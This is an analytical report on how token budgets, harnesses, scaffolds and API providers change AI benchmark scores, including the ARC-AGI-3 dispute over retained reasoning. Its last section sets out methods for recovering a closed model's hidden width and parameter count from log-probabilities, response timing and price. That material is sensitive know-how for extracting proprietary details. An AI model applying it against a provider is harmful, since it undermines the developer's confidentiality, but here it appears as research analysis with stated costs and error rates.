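For the two benchmarks with large gains, the spread is almost as large as the gain. An outsider who added 12 points to a FrontierMath score to allow for a bigger budget could easily be off by ten points. Each FrontierMath task counts for more than eight points here, so the average gain is fewer than two extra tasks. Newer models may also have seen the public problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

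McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves had levelled off, which they defined as a rate of improvement below one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

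Newer models generally reached higher scores at the largest token budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. On the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they also gained more than older models from each tenfold increase in tokens. A budget correction based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

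Scores also depend on how the system divides its compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

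These figures are for the largest budgets. With smaller budgets, ten short runs can be too short to make progress, and on TerminalBench splitting the budget gave better results only once the total reached somewhere between five and ten million tokens. HealthBench scores are continuous, so a run counted as a success if it reached the median score of 0.38. The right-hand column is pass@10, so a system that has to pick one run would score lower. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs.

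### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

AISI's post on the same research, *More compute, more capability*, says that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but the paper reports gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on these software benchmarks.

The paper and the post measure improvement from different starting budgets. The paper measures TerminalBench from 7.3 million tokens, so it covers only the last part of the post's range. It measures SWE-Bench Pro from 16 to 30 million tokens, which does not overlap with the post's range. Most of the improvement occurs below the paper's starting budgets. It is also unclear whether the post's 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. For a TerminalBench score that ends near 66%, a relative increase would be about 13 points.

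The size of the correction depends on how long the published evaluation let the model run. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations limit the model to between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to roughly 0.5 million and 16 million tokens. A score at the lower limit may considerably understate the model's ability, while a score at the upper limit probably misses little of what this kind of harness could elicit.

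### Time horizons depend on the budget

When a run stops at its token limit, nobody knows whether the model would have solved the task with more tokens. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Benchmarks normally count it as a failure, which lowers scores most on long tasks because they take more tokens.

AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve a task, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own CTFs. The relation was roughly a power law,

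tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0.

Under the fitted law, a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. AISI illustrates the scale with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These round numbers are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the fitted law, under which a task sixty times as long takes at most sixty times as many tokens. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend.

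*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a lower exponent, 0.644, for GPT-5.4 on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The human times came from the five fastest solvers of each puzzle, and the fit explained about half of the variation. The fit included only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time, which probably understates how fast its token use grows with difficulty.

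AISI's estimates for its CTFs show how much a model's time horizon can depend on the token limit. AISI uses an 80% horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about two hours to about 14. For another recent model, it increased from around 40 minutes to around four hours. Two reports that give horizons of two hours and 14 hours could therefore describe the same model, though a reader might think the second model was far better.

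The horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, whereas the power law implies that a token budget twenty times as large would make tasks 20 to 70 times as long feasible if tokens were the only obstacle. The comparison is loose, because the power law describes the fewest tokens with which any agent succeeded, while the horizon describes reliable success by one model. Still, it suggests that long tasks often fail for reasons that more tokens would not fix.

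The rate of progress also changes with the token budget. AISI earlier estimated that cyber horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens per task had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, it finds that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

The effect is visible in a single task, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation limited to 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, although scores for partial progress would still have shown which models got further.

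Many people can afford budgets of this size. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. Evaluation is expensive because evaluators run many tasks several times each. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail. A budget near the lowest point suits someone who wants solutions cheaply, but finding the model's limits requires a larger one.

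### Extrapolating from cheap runs

Predicting the score at 50 million tokens from runs that stop at two million would save a lot of money. AISI found that the success rate on its cyber tasks rose by about the same number of points with every doubling of the token budget, so the obvious method is to plot the score against the logarithm of the budget and extend the straight line. Suppose a model scores 5% with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the trend continues, each 25-fold increase in budget adds 25 points, and reaching 80% would take 50 million × 25², or about 31 billion tokens. The cost of further gains rises quickly, and the line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%.

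The line also need not keep the same slope as compute increases. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* and found that the tokens a model needs for a given task fall in a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Each task's curve is therefore S-shaped, rising mostly around a particular token budget, and the benchmark's smooth line comes from adding up tasks with different thresholds. If 20 tasks out of 100 need between one and ten million tokens, the score rises by 20 points over that range. The next tenfold increase could add another 20 points or none, depending on the thresholds of the tasks still unsolved.

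The time humans take to complete a task might help to place those thresholds, since it predicts token use to some extent. But AISI still lists it as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict high-budget performance, and is developing methods for making such predictions.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the overall distribution of successes in n attempts per task does not generally determine pass@k for k greater than n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Testing more tasks gives a more precise estimate of that distribution, but only more attempts per task can provide the missing information.

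If F is the share of tasks unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number of attempts, k, lies between F^(k/n) and F. It equals the lower limit when all tasks are equally difficult, and the upper limit when the unsolved tasks are impossible. For example, if half the tasks remain unsolved after 16 attempts, the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.5^62.5, which is practically zero, to one half.

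The full pattern of successes narrows the range of possible failure rates, but sometimes only slightly. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem by two of Meta's older Llama models. They estimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts from 16 attempts per problem. The highest rate consistent with the data ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. Using 64 attempts narrowed the range much further on some benchmarks. On one set of school mathematics problems, it determined the failure rate almost exactly, because a single very hard problem accounted for nearly all the remaining failures.

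Forecasters therefore have to assume how difficulty is distributed across problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to predict results at 10,000 attempts from samples of 10 to 1,000. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method based on the distribution of difficulty gave estimates that were too low. The paper proposes using a more flexible distribution, the beta-binomial, and making extra attempts on the hard problems. Singh and Singh tested a beta-binomial forecast on the school mathematics problems and found that, under one way of treating rare successes, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. They do not reject such forecasts, but want each one published with the full range of forecasts that fit the data.

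METR (2026) suggests that if performance is still improving at high spending, a score at one fixed budget is not a satisfactory measure, and it may be more useful for evaluators to report the slope. Depending on the task, the slope would be either the points gained per tenfold increase in spending or an elasticity, the percentage improvement for each 1% of extra spending.

### Where extra computation stops helping

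Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models of every release period, though that number has grown over time. A plateau is hard to interpret because the harness may have caused it. In the AISI study without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and few of those runs reached the token limit. A different harness might have got the model to try a new idea.

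Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a way to tell when a long run has stopped being worthwhile. They compared it with starting afresh each time. Suppose one person keeps the best of n independent attempts and another the best of m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first person wins with probability n/(n + m), and the odds are n to m. On the Elo scale this is a lead of

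400 × log₁₀(n/m),

so ten times as many attempts always add 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than 400 points from ten times the tokens is getting less from its accumulated work than it would from fresh starts.

Liu and colleagues tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. When the researchers pooled the problems, all of them had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets, after the harness had compacted their history a few times. In programming contests that run for days, the strongest human contestants kept improving and overtook the agents. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. The comparison needs tasks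 with an automatic score for every intermediate solution, which many real projects lack.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. Yang and colleagues cite a study of agents in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. In their own tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 application tasks normally and 55 when it was made to review its progress every two steps. On *InfoOrgBench*, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher effort setting and scored 1.0 points lower, a difference within the range of chance.

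The AISI curves cannot show this kind of harm because they credit each run with its best submission, so they never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs by the first or last submission, results dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then abandoned it. A customer who receives only the final answer would see the lower score.

Extra computation seems most useful when the system can test its work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test in which agents write training tasks for another model, the agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The added time let it run the other model on its drafts and adjust their difficulty, which it could not have judged by reasoning alone. Its scores on the three parts of the test also changed order, so a ranking of its strengths at 45 minutes would have been wrong at 180.

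Programmers can run tests and attackers can see whether they have broken in, but someone with an open research question usually has no such check. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions added 25.2 points when the harness reported to the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain depends on someone being able to pick out the correct submission afterwards.

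## The same model under different harnesses

On a long task, extra computation helps only if the model can still use its earlier results when it needs them. A language model's parameters do not change while it works, so it keeps nothing from one request to the next, and the harness has to send it any earlier results it needs. Two teams using different harnesses can therefore get very different scores from the same model on the same task.

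### One step of a long task

A harness repeats the same four operations until the task ends:

1. Assemble. It builds a request from the instructions, some of the history and the latest observation, such as a screen or the output of a command.
2. Call. It sends the request to the model, which writes its reasoning and then a reply containing an action.
3. Act. It finds the action in the reply, carries it out and collects the result.
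4. Store. It adds some of this to the history, and cuts or shortens older material if the history has grown too long.

Small choices in how a harness handles each step can affect the score. ARC Prize's harness for its puzzle games, for example, accepts either ordinary text that names an action or a structured reply with exactly one action. If the text mentions several moves, the harness carries out the last one, so a model that writes out its reasoning has to name its chosen move at the end.

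The form of the observation also affects performance. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one of these games. When each screen arrived as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given an image of the screen, in 12 when also given a description of the screen's structure, and in six when it could also write and run code. A person needs about ten. Banwait ran this test once, on one easy level, so it is evidence only that the effect can be large.

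Hidden reasoning causes a problem at the fourth step because the harness has no reasoning text to copy into the next request. The developer's programming interface (API) has to offer another way to carry the reasoning forward. With OpenAI's newer interface, the harness sends the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the reasoning that went with it. If the harness doesn't do this, the reasoning is lost after every action, and the next request includes the model's earlier moves but not the plan behind them.

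### The games and the scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on one cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so a player that loses those lessons is at a disadvantage.

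There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents for such games.

The score depends on the number of actions. Reasoning and tool calls are free. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, a completed level scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

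and an unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which the first level has weight 1, the second weight 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a very efficient level can only make up for a less efficient one.

Suppose a game has six levels, with a total weight of 21. An agent completes the first four, matching the human baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the next two. It scores 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25 on those levels, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/21, or 23%. If it had matched the human baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 48%.

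The square magnifies the effect of a poor harness. If a model explores everything twice because it has lost its earlier reasoning, it gets only a quarter of the credit for the levels it solves, and it may also solve fewer levels.

ARC Prize seems to have changed its definition of the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among the players who completed the level, which is easier to match. Anyone comparing scores from different months has to check which baseline applied.

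### GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on these games in July 2026, and the company looked for the cause in the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness: it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 full frames.

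OpenAI's own version of the harness kept the reasoning between actions and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens, probably because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

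OpenAI reported the 38.3% itself and had a commercial interest in a higher score. The comparison is still fairly strong evidence that the harness mattered, because both runs used the same model and games, and any memory of the public games from training would have been available in both. The comparison does not show how much each of the two changes contributed. Sol also received every frame as text, so not every model has as much difficulty with grids of numbers as Gemini did.

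Sol's 7.8% on the official leaderboard came from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for the 38.3%. There is also no reliable way to convert scores between the semi-private and public games. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as the harder set for ARC-AGI-3, but Sol scored higher on them in the official harness.

The same problem affects comparisons with other developers' models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 30.2% was a verified score, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that there was time to test only one reasoning level on these games. The two scores come from different games, harnesses and testers, so comparing them does not show which model is more capable.

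### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it itself with both kinds of harness, on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the scores and costs at every level of reasoning effort. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

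| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, because ARC Prize took the best result from each harness. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points, so no single correction would convert a Standard score into a Provider Adapter score, even for one model on one test.

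The effort setting also mattered more in the Standard harness, where scores varied by 45 points between settings. They varied by only three points in the Provider Adapter harness, but scores so close to 100% left little room for variation. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra at the "none" setting with the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort without it by 34 points. ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two within a column may be due to chance and don't show that "high" is a better setting than "max".

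More effort usually made the games cheaper to play, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns and each turn costs money. On most benchmarks, more effort raises the cost. ARC Prize also found that, on games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. This comparison covers 167 combinations of game and effort level, out of 480 if ARC Prize ran every public and semi-private game at all six levels. It excludes the games that Astra solved only with the adapter.

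ARC Prize tried a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

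### The dispute over which score counts

ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like measure, reasoning that if every model has the same plain interface, any difference in scores comes from the models. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

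Special harnesses warranted caution. The Decoder reported that, in testing with Duke University before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score depended heavily on the people who had studied the game.

OpenAI says its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. If so, a test that removes the reasoning measures the model in a condition it was not trained for and few customers would choose. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use the same settings as its products.

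François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

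Chollet's distinction is sensible, and it answers the objection from the Duke test. Retained reasoning contains nothing about any particular game, and Astra's 99.9% came from games that OpenAI did not have in advance. But the distinction does not make two adapter scores comparable as measures of two models. If one developer's compaction is better than another's, its higher score may be due to the compaction rather than the model.

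A common harness can also favor some models over others. Discarding reasoning probably does more harm to a model trained to depend on it than to one trained to write thorough notes. The Standard harness has also changed. While testing Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

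Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' Standard scores, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because all of them were obtained through the same minimal interface. Its 99.9% shows what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools, and is also the better lower bound on its capability. The comparison that spread most widely at launch, 99.9% against 7.8%, mixes the two setups, so it serves neither purpose. TNW acknowledged that its own coverage had made this comparison.

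### What the testers cannot read

In the Standard harness, Astra carries information from one turn to the next only in notes that ARC Prize can read. Astra wrote them in its own shorthand. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. A tester can check such a note against the screen to see whether the model has misunderstood a rule.

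Recorded reasoning makes it possible to diagnose a model's failures more closely. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning to find where the models went wrong.

With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize still has a replay of every action, but it cannot read the reasoning that Astra carries between them. The replay shows whether Astra solved a game and how efficiently. The testers cannot tell whether the carried state holds the rules of the game, a finished plan or all the earlier reasoning, or what compaction removed. They also have only OpenAI's description of how the state was produced. Because some of the inference procedure is inside the state, an outsider cannot separate the model's contribution from that of OpenAI's servers.

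This limits how well the score predicts performance in other uses. A customer might reach Astra through a service that does not pass the state back, or use a harness that rebuilds the history from visible text. Either setup would be closer to ARC Prize's Standard harness, and 99.9% would be a poor forecast of the result. Testers could learn more by switching off retained reasoning and compaction one at a time. They could do this without access to the state itself, as long as the API lets them turn each feature off.

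### Verified scores since September

Several other models have since come close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists one verified ARC-AGI-3 score for each model.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 5.81% |
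| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

The table does not name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the other high scores may also come from adapters. The table still lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78%. Scores for the Sol models rise by 89 points in under three months, and a reader cannot tell how much of that rise came from the harness. The low score for DeepSeek's open-weight model is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the table does not show whether it had context management comparable to Astra's.

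Harness design can help open-weight models too. Banwait built a harness that describes each screen's objects and geometry to an open-weight Qwen model and lets it act by writing code. It scored 16.53 in the official competition on hidden games, on a single GPU without internet access. His first attempt, adapted from someone else's harness, had scored at most 0.27. Because Banwait designed his harness around these games, Chollet's rule would exclude it from a comparison of models. The score still shows that a determined user can sometimes get far better results from an open-weight model than its Standard results.

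### Scaffolds and providers on other tests

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because its games are long and its scoring penalizes wasted moves. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Across three scaffolds, the two models scored between about 55% and 72%, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI concluded in its review of the benchmark that the scaffold determines the result as much as the model's raw ability does. The gap Pimpale and colleagues saw with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was larger, at nearly 30 points, but they compared a deliberately plain harness with the best public one.

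The setup matters much less on single questions. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The test has 198 questions, so one run has a standard error of about three points, and chance could explain the whole range. The harness seems to matter more when a task takes more steps, but these results come from different models, and some of the harnesses compared differed more than others.

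Evaluators of software skills face the same choice as ARC Prize. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model works through the same plain command line. The UK AI Security Institute also used one simple harness, with compaction, in its study of token budgets. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, so even its own scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

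The API used to access a model can also change its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API and the widely used format that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. Both figures come from the developers themselves, who have an interest in customers using their APIs.

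Open-weight models add another source of error, because many companies run the same downloaded parameters on their own servers and sell access. Epoch AI found that the choice of provider caused more variation in scores than anything else involved in accessing a model. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, some returned empty or unfinished answers, and others set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In one case the reasoning effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high.

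Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. If a share e of the questions ends in such failures, and the rest are typical of the whole set, the measured score is (1 − e) times the true score. A model that would answer 80% correctly scores 40% if half of its questions fail. Epoch AI counted these errors because it was evaluating the providers. When it publishes scores for models, it normally makes sure no such errors remain.

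Provider faults affected newer models more than established ones, because providers take time to find them. Yet people most want independent scores when a model is new. The developer's own API can serve as a reference, although Epoch AI notes that it often gives weaker guarantees about data security, which concerns evaluators who need to keep their test questions secret. Evaluators therefore often begin by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published, and look for a fault in the provider if they cannot.

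## Estimating a secret model's size from its answers, speed and price

Anyone can look up how many parameters an open-weight model has, and the number is the same whichever company serves it. Customers of a closed model see only its answers, how fast they arrive and what they cost. All three depend partly on the model's size, so researchers have tried to estimate it from them.

### Why output probabilities reveal a model's width

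A language model turns the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. The number d is the hidden dimension, or width. The last layer holds a list of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state and that token's list entry by entry and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose that d is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose lists are (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Three prompts might give these scores:

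| Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus three times the second. An outsider could discover this from the scores alone. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows, because the hidden state has only two numbers.

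The rank of a table of numbers is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If H holds the hidden states and W the tokens' lists, the table of scores is Z = HWᵀ, and its rank is at most the model's width, d. With enough varied prompts and tokens, the rank normally equals d. The limit is easy to notice because the vocabulary is much larger than the width. The open model OLMo-3 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

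Probabilities work almost as well as scores. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a number shared by every token under that prompt, and subtracting that number raises the table's rank by at most one. Rounding is a bigger problem because servers often keep only about three decimal digits, and the errors make every row slightly independent of the others. The analyst therefore measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table and looks for the point where the contributions fall to the level of rounding error.

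In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues and, separately, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues used this argument to recover the widths of commercial models. At the time, customers could raise or lower the score of a chosen token. This changed the other tokens' probabilities by an amount that depended on the chosen token's probability, so customers could reconstruct the scores one token at a time. Carlini's team also recovered the last layer, up to a rotation. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues report that most commercial providers have since restricted this control and now return only the log-probability of the token the model produced. They suggest that the 2024 results may be why.

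### Recovering the width through a restricted interface

Ellis and colleagues developed a method called NightVision that needs only that single log-probability and the response time. The rank argument requires log-probabilities for the same tokens under many prompts, but a customer now sees a token's log-probability only when the model produces that token. NightVision therefore uses prompts of random characters, which make the next token so hard to predict that the model produces a wide variety of tokens. After enough repetitions, many of the same tokens have appeared under thousands of different prompts, and their log-probabilities form the table.

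The repetition is slow and expensive. The largest runs used 20,000 prompts with up to a million requests each, or about 800 billion tokens. At a thousand requests per second, that would take about 230 days, and at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $800,000. Ellis and colleagues found that estimating the width of models with billions of parameters took more than 200 billion tokens. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method.

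The test covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for models that divide their parameters into experts. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12, but the worst errors were 49% to 64%. Too few requests tend to make the estimate too low. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, but even with the largest budget the method placed it between 1,655 and 3,077. No model in the test was wider than 4,096, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a width of 7,168, so a leading model would probably take even more requests.

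NightVision estimates the number of layers from the time a model takes to begin its answer. When the prompt is very long, the model spends most of that time comparing the tokens of the prompt with one another, and the time is roughly

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt, and α and β come from timing models of known size. With T measured and d already estimated, the only unknown is L. The parameter count then follows from the usual proportions of a layer. With the default proportions that Ellis and colleagues use, it comes to about

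P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256, this gives the correct figure of 8.0 billion.

An error in the width affects the parameter count less than the d² suggests. The timing determines the product of L and d, so if the width estimate is 23% too high, the estimated number of layers is correspondingly too low, and the parameter count is only about 23% too high. But the timing also introduces errors. For models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates of layers and parameters were off by about 53% on average even when the researchers supplied the true width. With NightVision's own width estimates, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. With an error of 53%, a model estimated at 100 billion parameters could actually have 65 billion or 213 billion.

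The error can be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, so the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters. That is close to the 3.4 billion it uses for each token, but the model has 30.5 billion in total. Someone who did not know it was a mixture-of-experts model would underestimate its size by a factor of nine.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision only on open models that they ran themselves. They timed one request at a time, whereas a commercial server has other customers and may make requests wait. Correcting for unfamiliar hardware also requires timing other models on the same platform. The researchers turned reasoning off in the Qwen models that had the option. If a service always reasons before its first visible token, both halves of the method would fail, because the log-probability would depend on hidden text that changes with every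 request and the response time would include the reasoning. NightVision might therefore work on a service that returns log-probabilities with reasoning off, but not on one that withholds log-probabilities or always reasons.

### Speed and price

Speed in ordinary use can also help estimate a model's size, without long prompts or millions of requests. Epoch AI has estimated model sizes from the speed and price of commercial services, an approach called inference economics. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

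The calculation starts from how a server writes text. For each new token, the processors have to read the parameters they need from memory, and for a large model this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the processors read W bytes per second at best and achieve a share u of that in practice, and each parameter takes up q bytes, the number of parameters read per token is

N ≈ uW / (qv),

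where v is the speed in tokens per second.

Suppose a service generates 100 tokens per second. An outsider guesses that it runs on eight chips that can together read 24 trillion bytes per second, that it reaches half that rate, and that each parameter takes up one byte. On these guesses, the server reads 120 billion bytes per token, so the model has 120 billion parameters. Every input except the speed is a guess, and the table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

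| Changed assumption | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 120 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 60 billion |
| Half a byte per parameter | 240 billion |
| Sixteen chips | 240 billion |
| Two tokens from each pass through the model | 240 billion |

The last row can occur because some services use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. An outsider who assumes the large model makes a full pass for every token will underestimate its size. Errors in the same direction multiply, so if each parameter took half a byte and the model ran on sixteen chips, the estimate would be 480 billion parameters.

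Servers also handle many customers at once, in a batch. At each step, the processors read the parameters once for the whole batch, but they also read the stored history of each conversation. If 40 customers share the server in the example, and each conversation has a billion bytes of history, then 40 billion of the 120 billion bytes are history, and the model would have only 80 billion parameters.

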